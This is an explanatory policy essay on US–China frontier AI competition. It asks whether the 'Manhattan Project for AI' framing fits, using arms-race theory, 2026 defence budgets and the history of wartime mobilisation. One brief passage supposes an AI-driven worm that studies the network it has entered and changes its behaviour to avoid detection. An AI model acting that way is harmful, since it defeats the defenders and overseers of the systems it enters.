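# State Mobilisation and Private Competition in Frontier AI Development

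## Who builds frontier AI, and where the war comparison comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text, and now images and sound, and can write software, work through mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nearly all frontier developers, the organisations that train these systems, are companies, not government laboratories.

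The main frontier AI developers in the United States in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) gives an explicitly partial list of those in China: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University. American developers mostly keep their models closed, so customers pay for access but never see the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge far less. Luong judged in March 2026 that the best American models were still somewhat ahead, though the gap had narrowed a great deal over the previous year.

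Many of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at most intellectual work.

Building a frontier model takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. By Luong's figures, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, more than thirty times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the leading Chinese model of 2025. Compute needs electricity. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that pooling most of America's AI chips by the end of 2027 would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City draws on average. Researchers matter because much of the skill is in choosing data, keeping thousands of chips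 working together and testing ideas at small scale before paying for the large run.

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on long-lived AI assets such as data centres and chips (capital expenditure) in 2025, according to an estimate that Luong cites. The same source put spending by China's major cloud providers below $40 billion, though a Bank of America estimate for the whole country was as high as $98 billion.

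Governments rarely build frontier AI, but they buy it. The US Department of Defense had a contract with Anthropic until the company resisted the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which courts have found unlawful, according to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine. Some governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, examines them for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the means to make them.

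Governments regulate AI to different degrees. The European Union has a general AI law, and Chinese developers work within limits set by the Communist Party. Axios (2025) described the US federal government's "light-touch approach" at the start of Donald Trump's second term, and in 2026 the heads of American companies still decided whether to release a model.

### The comparison since 2024

People have described AI as a race for years. The more specific comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the US government's secret programme to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. This comparison is widely used in large part because of what three people or bodies put forward between June 2024 and February 2025.

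In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted to handle superintelligence. This was mainly a forecast, though he plainly preferred such a project to the alternatives. Researchers debated it and rechecked some of his calculations. Berg and Ho used newer data and found that a data centre of the size he expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had estimated. That would make any national project more powerful, but it does not show whether there will be one.

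Five months after the essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended such a programme. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to monitor how economic ties with China affect American national security. It reports to Congress every year and can only make recommendations. Luong now works there as a policy analyst. All twelve members approved the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), submitted on 19 November. The report contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the members marked as the most important. The first on the list is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

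Under that headline the Commission proposed two measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first and steer industrial supply for national defence. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before lower-rated and ordinary ones. Berg and Ho point out that the original Manhattan Project got precedence over other orders in much the same way, with a priority called AAA.

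The Commission asked for much less than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. People who speak of a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually mean a national programme, started by the government, that pools frontier AI resources under state direction. Berg and Ho add a test of size, which is that spending on compute should reach a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project at its peak (0.4 per cent) or the Apollo programme (0.8 per cent). The Commission wanted the government to start the programme, but it did not ask for the companies' resources to be pooled, and it named no sum. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also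 been carried out through contracts with industry.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave its reasons in a chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Its main argument is that the first country to get ahead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and benefit economically for decades. The Commission thought AI could give either side a strategic advantage in a conflict in the Indo-Pacific. It described Chinese work on autonomous unmanned systems, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare", as well as a 2017 state plan to make China a leader in AI by 2030.

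The rest of the chapter supports the recommendation less well. The Commission found the United States ahead in most of the ingredients of AI, including models, total compute and advanced chips. It cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced chips. Its evidence also concerns AI in general, and AGI comes up only where the commissioners recommend racing to it. They made a fair case that China wants to lead in AI, but gave hardly any evidence that it was trying to reach AGI first.

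Their definition of AGI also leaves the goal of the race unclear. They wrote that AGI is "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first part by matching people, but the second part is much closer to superintelligence.

Kuiken argued, in effect, that nobody should wait for evidence. He told Axios that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. His warning had some basis, since DeepSeek had released R1, a model close to the American frontier, only the month before. This is a sensible reason to take precautions, but a weak reason to say that a race for AGI has already begun. Asked about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks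 along the way and said he would rather the US government had the capability than China's.

The Commission's idea at first led to more proposals. In early 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a think-tank memo to the president, built on the Manhattan model. Its proposals included several parallel national AGI programmes and a computing cluster on a military base, led by a general. The memo also noted that the United States had "no explicitly named national AGI program". In July 2025 Berg and Ho still described a national project as something that might never happen.

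Luong, a member of the Commission's staff, gave a rather different account of China in 2026. She wrote that China was seeking leadership through open models and rapid use of AI across its economy, but left open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of chips. She also wrote that the Chinese term English speakers often translate as AGI means broadly capable AI, not necessarily AI that equals human intelligence.

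Energy Secretary Chris Wright brought the comparison into the cabinet. Wright, a former fracking executive, had been in office for three weeks when he called AI "the next Manhattan Project" outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house in New Mexico, the Los Alamos Daily Post reported in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. Later that week, on 28 February 2025, he spoke at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where wartime workers had enriched uranium for the bomb. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, as quoted by the radio station WPLN, and added that the United States had to win this race as it had won the last.

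Wright was asking mainly for electricity. WPLN reported that his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, chiefly to power AI. In WUOT's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025), he argued that the country should not be afraid of consuming energy to win what he called the "AI arms race". He seems to have compared AI to the Manhattan Project because of its urgency, as the laboratory did in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. He did not propose that the state take over AI development. He and Greg Brockman, president of the frontier developer OpenAI, were there to launch a joint session of more than 1,000 government scientists and OpenAI employees, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025).

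Wright kept using the line, posting on X that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which brings 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and the Energy Department's laboratories to speed up scientific research with AI. By July 2026 the department had chosen 278 first projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. These figures come from *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The article also reports that American officials compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

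The Genesis Mission, though, is a programme for using AI in science, not for training the next frontier model. Companies lead only 19 of its 278 projects, while universities lead 168. Its funding is also modest. Huxiu puts the federal commitment at a little over $5 billion, while Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak spending, scaled to today's economy, at about $122 billion. If Washington spent the whole Genesis commitment in one year, it would be roughly 4 per cent of that peak.

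The US government has meanwhile used stronger race language. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with the line "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, not superintelligence in the sense that researchers use. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Who develops AI has not changed, however. In Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche promises that it "will continue to be powered by American innovators".

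### What the comparison runs together

Aschenbrenner predicted that the state would take charge of AGI, the Commission asked Congress to fund a programme, and Wright announced that one was under way. The war comparison covers at least three separate questions, so citing these statements as if they made the same claim causes a good deal of confusion.

States are in an arms race when two or more rivals build up military power unusually fast in response to each other. Evidence of an arms race has to show what governments' armed forces are acquiring and whether they are acquiring it because of what the other side is doing. OpenAI hurrying to release a model before Google does is evidence of a commercial race, in which firms compete to bring out a better product first to gain revenue, investment and market position. The two kinds of race can intensify each other, but even an intense race of one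 kind does not prove that the other exists.

In a wartime mobilisation, a state sets one urgent goal and directs money, industry and people towards it, by compulsion where needed. Budgets, priority orders and who gives instructions to whom are good evidence of mobilisation, while speeches about urgency are weak evidence. States can arm against each other for decades without mobilising their economies. A government can also mobilise without an enemy state, and the think-tank memo's model for its military cluster is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines.

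Whether anyone should mobilise is a separate question, and evidence about the present cannot settle it alone. Someone might believe that the United States and China are in an arms race and still oppose a crash programme, because it would push China to start its own or leave less time to make the technology safe. Someone else might doubt that there is an arms race but want the government in charge anyway, because they do not trust a few chief executives with systems this powerful. Kuiken's argument combines a guess about what China may do with a preference for American democracy over the Chinese government. Both may be right, but neither changes the fact that companies are building the systems.

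## What an arms race is, and whether AI competition is one

Governments regularly buy new weapons, usually with a rival in mind, so scholars who study arms races need a way to tell a race from ordinary modernisation. Michael Wallace published one of the stricter tests in 1979. Paul Scharre used it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) to argue that there is no AI arms race. Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

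Wallace counted a rivalry as an arms race when the military spending of two or more countries grew abnormally fast at the same time. The growth had to come from the rivalry rather than domestic politics. The countries also had to be "roughly comparable" in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depended heavily on each other. He put ordinary growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for spending or forces growing much faster than usual.

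The textbook arms race is the competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. James Lewis, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, traces the popular idea of an arms race to the naval competition of the late nineteenth century, when Britain built ships to keep its lead and its European rivals built them to match or overtake it. Anyone could see who was ahead by counting ships. The count did not show whether a navy could use its ships well, as Lewis notes, but it gave each government a definite number to react to.

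The security dilemma is the usual explanation for how governments that do not want a war can still end up in an arms race. John Herz wrote about it in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the standard definition in 1978, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A fleet that protects a country's own trade can also blockade its neighbour. The neighbour can see the ships but not the intentions behind them, so it builds ships too, and both countries may end up poorer and no more secure. Charles Glaser later added that making a rival less secure may deter an attack, and causes trouble only when the rival responds. Even then, arming is sometimes the right choice, so a race that began this way was not necessarily a mistake.

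States also react to what they believe about a rival, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, leading American experts thought the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles and pushed for a crash programme to close this "missile gap". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 1961 US intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty on the American side. The United States was building fast to match Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist.

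AI makes this sort of mistake easier. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre pointed out that a government can count a rival's aircraft and tanks but has no good way, without fighting, of knowing whose software for controlling drone swarms is better. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has warned that a country could fairly easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to pursue something that does not exist.

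### The argument that there is no AI arms race

Scharre did not deny that the United States and China are rivals. He accepted that they arguably meet Wallace's conditions about comparable strength and closely linked policies. His argument, laid out in steps, is this:

1. Countries are in an arms race only if their military spending is growing abnormally fast because of their rivalry.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that people can use it across most of the economy, and most investment in it does not go into weapons.
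3. Armed forces spend very little on AI compared with everything else they buy.
4. Military competition in AI is therefore not an arms race.

Scharre described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Industrial technology made countries stronger in war largely by making them richer. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent of the world's manufactured goods, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of its land. Scharre thought that AI's effect on productivity could likewise matter more in the long run than AI weapons, which is a good reason to take the competition seriously that has little to do with arms.

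As evidence on spending, he cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US defence budget for 2020 included $5 billion for AI research and development, roughly 0.7 per cent of a total of over $700 billion.

The argument has a small gap. Wallace's test concerns how fast total military spending grows, but 0.7 per cent is a share, and even a tiny share can be growing very quickly. Still, the arithmetic supports Scharre's conclusion. If the rest of the budget had grown at an ordinary 5 per cent, AI spending would have had to rise about eightfold in one year to push total growth to 10 per cent.

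A more serious difficulty is that private companies pay for most AI development, so an armed force could gain considerable capability with little of it appearing in a defence budget. Scharre anticipated this objection and replied that counting private investment would raise the total but make the word "arms" even harder to justify, because most of that money does not go into weapons. His reply holds as long as civilian and military AI are different products. That difference is much less obvious for a language model that helps both a company's programmers and a military headquarters than it is for a cargo ship and a battleship.

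In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre estimated that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and he still rejected the phrase "arms race". He preferred "adoption competition". He argued that armies rarely win by getting a technology first and gain much more from working out how to use it, as they had to with the tank and the aeroplane.

### What the 2026 defence budgets show

In April 2026 the Pentagon set out a request that would take US defence spending to $1.5 trillion in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. Newsmax's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Includes $750 Billion for Ships, Jets* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, calls this by far the largest yearly increase since the Second World War. The request is about 44 per cent higher than the previous year's, when Trump asked for $892.6 billion and then a further $150 billion. Even after inflation,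 that increase is well above the top of Wallace's range.

Congress has not agreed to it, however. Some $350 billion of the total depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Shortly before an 11 December deadline to keep the government funded, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the bill appeared to be at a dead end. Without it, the request is about 10 per cent higher than the previous year's combined request, and less after inflation, which is around the low end of Wallace's range.

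China's official defence budget for 2026 rose by 7 per cent to 1.909 trillion yuan, the smallest rise since 2021, according to Reuters' *China boosts defence spending 7% in drive to modernise by 2035* (2026). James Char, a scholar of the Chinese military, told Reuters that the budget has grown roughly in line with the economy plus inflation. A 7 per cent rise is faster than what Wallace counts as ordinary growth but well short of an arms race.

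| | Total | Rise on previous year, before inflation | AI and joint command systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full request | $1.5 trillion | about 44% | $58.5 billion (about 4%) |
| United States, without the reconciliation bill | $1.15 trillion | about 10% | about $12.5 billion (about 1%) |
| China, official budget | 1.909 trillion yuan | 7% | no figure |

Wallace required at least two countries to speed up their military spending together, and on the official figures only one is trying to. The Straits Times' *China to spend 7% more on defence amid a widening graft purge* (2026) reports that Chinese military spending grew much faster in the two decades before 2016, by an average of about 15 per cent a year. By this measure, China looked more like a country in an arms race before today's language models existed than it does now.

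The Chinese figure may be too low. Analysts told The Straits Times that it leaves out paramilitary forces and research and development, which would probably include much military AI work. In December 2026, the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimated that China had spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). That estimate supports the view that the two countries are comparable in strength. But a total for one year does not show how fast spending is growing, so it does not settle whether China passes the test.

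The American increase is mostly about other things. Jules Hurst, a senior Pentagon budget official, said that about 52 per cent of the request would go on munitions, planes, tanks and ships, according to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justified the committee's own version of the budget by citing China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and munitions stocks that the year's military operations had shown to be too small. There is also some doubt about whether any rival explains the total. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, said that Trump "thought of the highest number he could fathom and then tweeted it", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense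 Request*. Coons is a political opponent of Trump, but if he is even partly right, part of the increase fails Wallace's condition that the rivalry itself should drive spending.

AI has a much larger place in this request than in earlier budgets. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports $58.5 billion for AI and the systems that connect commanders across the armed forces, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" to be built over several years. A further $53.6 billion is for drones. Without that money, the request would still be about a third higher than the previous year's. A government could pass Wallace's test on total spending while buying no AI, so the total alone cannot show that there is an *AI* arms race.

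The budget item that looks most like an arms race is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body in charge of autonomous weapons. Its funding would rise from roughly $225 million to about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. Newsmax reports that officials told reporters the vast majority would go towards applying existing technology. Not all of this technology is AI in any strong sense. Scharre observed in late 2025 that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely.

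Both the drone money and the $46 billion for the AI arsenal are in the stalled reconciliation request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate's regular defence bill adds only $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Without reconciliation, the $58.5 billion for AI and command systems would fall to about $12.5 billion. That is roughly 1 per cent of the remaining request, almost exactly the share Scharre gave in 2025.

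The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has also left the Pentagon with less money for AI. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that the Pentagon pays for most of its commands' AI software out of the same accounts as training and maintenance, and that the war has drained them. In June, weeks after Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, the White House asked Congress for an emergency $87.6 billion but set aside none of it specifically for AI software. Lackey openly says that his company sells such software and would gain from a dedicated fund. His account still fits the budget figures, which show the government paying for fuel and missiles before AI, even though it describes AI as an urgent military need.

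### Whether AI is a weapon

Lewis goes further than Scharre, writing for CEPA that AI "is not a weapon; it is a software tool and not easily made lethal" and that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. He is plainly right that AI as a whole is not a weapon, since most of what people do with language models is not military.

Hacking complicates the comparison between AI and electricity, which may power a weapons factory but does not attack anyone. A model that can find a flaw in a computer system, write the code to exploit it and carry out the break-in comes much closer to being a weapon itself. In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on the company's own scale. The British government's AI Security Institute has examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for the same kind of ability.

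Scharre expects armed forces to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare. Drones need fuel, spare parts and transport to the front, whereas an AI system can operate directly on a computer network. In the interview with Rodriguez, he used Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet, to explain what could change. Conficker copied itself from machine to machine, but people had to write each new version as defenders caught up. A more capable program might examine the network it had entered and change its behaviour to avoid detection.

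So the statement that AI is not a weapon no longer holds for every model. This supports the arms race claim less than it might seem to. Engineers can use the same skill to find and repair flaws that attackers use to find and exploit them, and a company rates what its model could do, not what any government has acquired. OpenAI built Astra as a commercial product. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $20.5 billion for cyber capabilities, about 1.4 per cent of the total requested, but MeriTalk describes the money's purpose as defending against skilled intruders and making the military's own networks more secure.

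The cyber evidence matters more for the security dilemma. If one model can serve a bank, a hospital and a military hacking unit, a rival government cannot tell from the outside which use its owners intend. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in a chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that checking on a rival would mean prying into its economic as well as its military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Without such measures, a data centre that a company builds to sell subscriptions can look threatening to Beijing or Washington.

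Scharre thinks the security dilemma describes military AI better than the arms race does, and he worries most about speed. If one side lets machines decide faster, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. High-frequency trading has already produced sudden market crashes in this way. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can do that in a war. Scharre allows that this competition, which would not need a large budget, is an arms race in the biologists' sense, where predator and prey keep evolving against each other and neither gets ahead.

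### The missing finish line

Another objection concerns the word "race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that the space race had an obvious end, an American flag on the Moon, while AI has none. Whoever builds the best model this year will have to build a better one next year. They also think that racing ahead can help the country behind, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release proved that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked on the same principle. Rivals can also train their own systems on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

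Some leads last for decades, such as those held by the makers of stealth aircraft and of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute these leads to factories, capital and practical know-how that outsiders find hard to copy. AI development depends on these too, because it needs enormous numbers of advanced chips. Their argument is therefore stronger for ideas about how to build a model than for the hardware that runs it.

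Their objection that AI competition has no finish line also doesn't rule out an arms race. The Anglo-German naval race had no finish line either, and Wallace's test does not require one. Two states can keep arming against each other for as long as they can afford to. The objection does weaken the idea of *winning*, which is central to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call to race to AGI and to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan said the United States had to win the AI race as it had won the space race.

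People who think AI has a finish line usually point to recursive self-improvement. An AI system good enough at AI research could help to build a better one, which would be better still at research, and the first developer to build such a system might gain a permanent lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, arguing that technologies usually bring diminishing returns and that, with language models, each equal step in performance has so far required multiplying the computing power. Limits on hardware and electricity would also slow the leader. Unless progress is exponential, rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

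Whether they would depends on how the pace of progress changes. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every six months and the follower is always six months behind. The leader then stays twice as capable. If progress slows for everyone, the ratio shrinks and the lead matters less. If progress speeds up, the same six months gives a growing advantage. Arbel and Tokson's conclusion follows if progress slows, but nobody knows yet whether it will.

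Even a growing lead would end the competition only if the leader used it to force the rival to stop. Arbel and Tokson say that this would mean conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation, and that politicians who talk about winning should admit this. James Fearon, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, doubts that AGI could make such a victory safe against a country with nuclear weapons. To disarm it, the attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon in a single strike, without ever having rehearsed it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and keep important systems off any network.

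Fearon may well be right about the technology, but belief in a finish line could still be dangerous. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders act on what they expect AGI to do. A government that thought its rival was months away from neutralising its nuclear weapons might attack first, even if the rival was nowhere near doing so. The missile gap was a similar misjudgement of a rival's progress, but here leaders would think they had less time to act. Sarah Kreps concludes that the dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals being open with each other, which would be hard for governments that already suspect the worst.

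### Five races instead of one

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND still use the word "race" but think there are at least five AI races. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2025 and summarised it in an online essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

AI competition between the United States and China can be divided into five races. The first is to innovate, which is what most people mean by the race to AGI. Kahl and Mitre gave the United States a narrow and fragile lead in this race, with the best Chinese models only months behind. The second is to put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Kahl and Mitre thought China had an advantage here because the state requires companies and the military to work together, whereas American agencies buy slowly and do not get early access to the newest models.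 The third is to spread AI through the economy. American companies were strong in software but behind in manufacturing, where China installs more industrial robots than any other country. The fourth is over whose chips, data centres and technical standards the rest of the world uses. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said America would be winning if 80 per cent of the world used its technology. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries would do better to avoid.

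Distinguishing five contests is more useful than describing a single race because a country can lead in one and lose in another. A government that put all its resources into reaching AGI first could find that its own army and factories were slow to use it. The distinction also makes it easier to judge whether AI competition is an arms race, because only the competition to use AI in national security is mainly about military power. That competition is close to what Scharre calls an adoption competition. The contest over global technology is largely about market share.

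But "race" is an odd word for some of these. If Chinese factories automate faster, American factories keep working, and American consumers may get cheaper goods. Kahl and Mitre would say economic strength eventually becomes military strength, as it did for Europe in the nineteenth century. That is true over several decades, but it is also true of steel, shipbuilding and education.

A race to the bottom does not even need a rival. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, and in April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 US service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

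## What wartime mobilisation is: four historical cases

Six questions help to tell a wartime mobilisation, in which a state directs its economy towards one urgent goal, from ordinary public spending and ordinary business:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who pays?
3. Can the state compel companies and people to take part?
4. Does the state merge competitors or assign them tasks, or does it leave them to compete?
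5. How secret is the work?
6. What ends it?

A programme looks more like a mobilisation the further it departs from the way a company develops a product in peacetime. In peacetime, the company's managers set the goal, and its investors and customers pay. Nobody has to supply the company, its rivals can do as they like, and it keeps only commercial secrets. The company stops development when the product no longer makes money.

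People who want a similar effort for AI usually cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme or Operation Warp Speed. The Manhattan Project was a small part of the American mobilisation for war production in 1942–45 and depended on that system for nearly everything it bought.

### American war production

The American government began to take control of industry before the country entered the war. On 28 June 1940, about seventeen months before Pearl Harbor, Congress allowed the president to put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. From January 1942 a single agency, the War Production Board, controlled most of this priority system. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the atomic bomb project, explained the system in an official history of its purchasing.

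The Board's simplest tool was the priority rating. Officials ranked each war programme by urgency, and the programme's buyers put its rating on their orders. A factory had to accept rated orders and schedule them by rank. This worked less well as more programmes got high ratings. By early 1943 about 80 per cent of General Electric's orders were rated AA-1, the second-highest rating, so buyers with a lower rating could expect a long wait.

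A high rating also did not increase the supply of copper. The Board therefore divided up steel, copper and aluminium itself each quarter, based on government agencies' forecasts of their needs. It also froze the production schedules for some scarce goods so that urgent new orders would not keep interrupting work on earlier ones. Where orders still conflicted, the Board could send a manufacturer a written directive to move one customer's order ahead of another's, give goods already promised to one customer to another, or use its workers where the Board chose.

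The armed forces got 75 per cent of all new machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. In September 1942 the government decided to ration petrol for civilians nationwide, and in the spring of 1943 it extended rationing to shoes, meat and processed foods.

Stine's Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), puts the Manhattan Project's cost in its most expensive year at 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP. Federal spending must therefore have been around 40 per cent of GDP, most of it for the war.

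Companies such as General Electric remained separate businesses and still ran their own factories, but the government decided whose orders they filled first and often what they made. The end of the fighting removed the reason for these controls. The Board closed on 3 November 1945, less than three months after Japan surrendered, and a civilian agency gradually lifted the remaining restrictions.

### The Manhattan Project

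American scientists began to press for atomic research in 1939 because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. For the next two years, scientists ran the work, which took place mostly in university laboratories.

The Army joined the project when the work shifted from research to building factories. According to the Department of Energy's history *Manhattan Project* (2010), the Army's Corps of Engineers took over site selection, engineering, the purchase of materials and about 60 per cent of the proposed 1943 budget. The scientists kept control of university research and small trial plants. In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project.

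Companies designed, built and ran most of the large plants. At Oak Ridge, for example, one plant used huge magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The work on it went roughly like this:

- Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had developed the method and supplied the experimental data.
- Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, designed and built the plant.
- Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers and Chapman Valve made parts, and General Electric supplied electrical equipment.
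- Tennessee Eastman hired and trained the operators and ran the plant.
- Groves chose the contractors, set the deadlines and approved the design.

In January 1943 Groves told the contractors to have the first 96 separation tanks running by July, although nobody had settled the design. To save time he also skipped the usual trial plant. This set the project back when the magnets short-circuited, and in December Groves had to shut down the first set of tanks. The first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

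In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen argue that the Army's main contribution to the Manhattan Project was to give the scientists what they needed, including land, power, roads and security. Kwon is a serving Army general and wants the Army to do something similar for AI, so he has a reason to stress its role. But the Department of Energy's history largely supports their account. It compares the Manhattan District to a large construction company, although one that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes in secret.

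Groves did not force his main contractors to join. He wanted DuPont, the chemical company, to build and run the plutonium plant, and appealed to its managers' patriotism. They were reluctant and thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low, but they agreed. Groves told the company to start design and construction on 1 December 1942, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, on which the plutonium plan depended.

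Groves also decided how far the scientists could compete. Laboratories at Berkeley, Columbia, Chicago and Virginia were working on rival ways to make bomb material. In November 1942 the project's leaders cancelled Virginia's centrifuge and sent the other three methods straight to full-scale production. When none of the uranium methods worked well enough alone, Groves combined them into one production line, feeding slightly enriched uranium from one plant into another. This would have been much harder to arrange if each method had belonged to a company with its own shareholders.

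Secrecy was so strict that many workers found out what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and Stine writes that in February 1944 congressional leaders in effect gave the project a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about it. The first cost estimate was $148 million for 1942–44, and the final cost was $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much.

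### How the project got its materials

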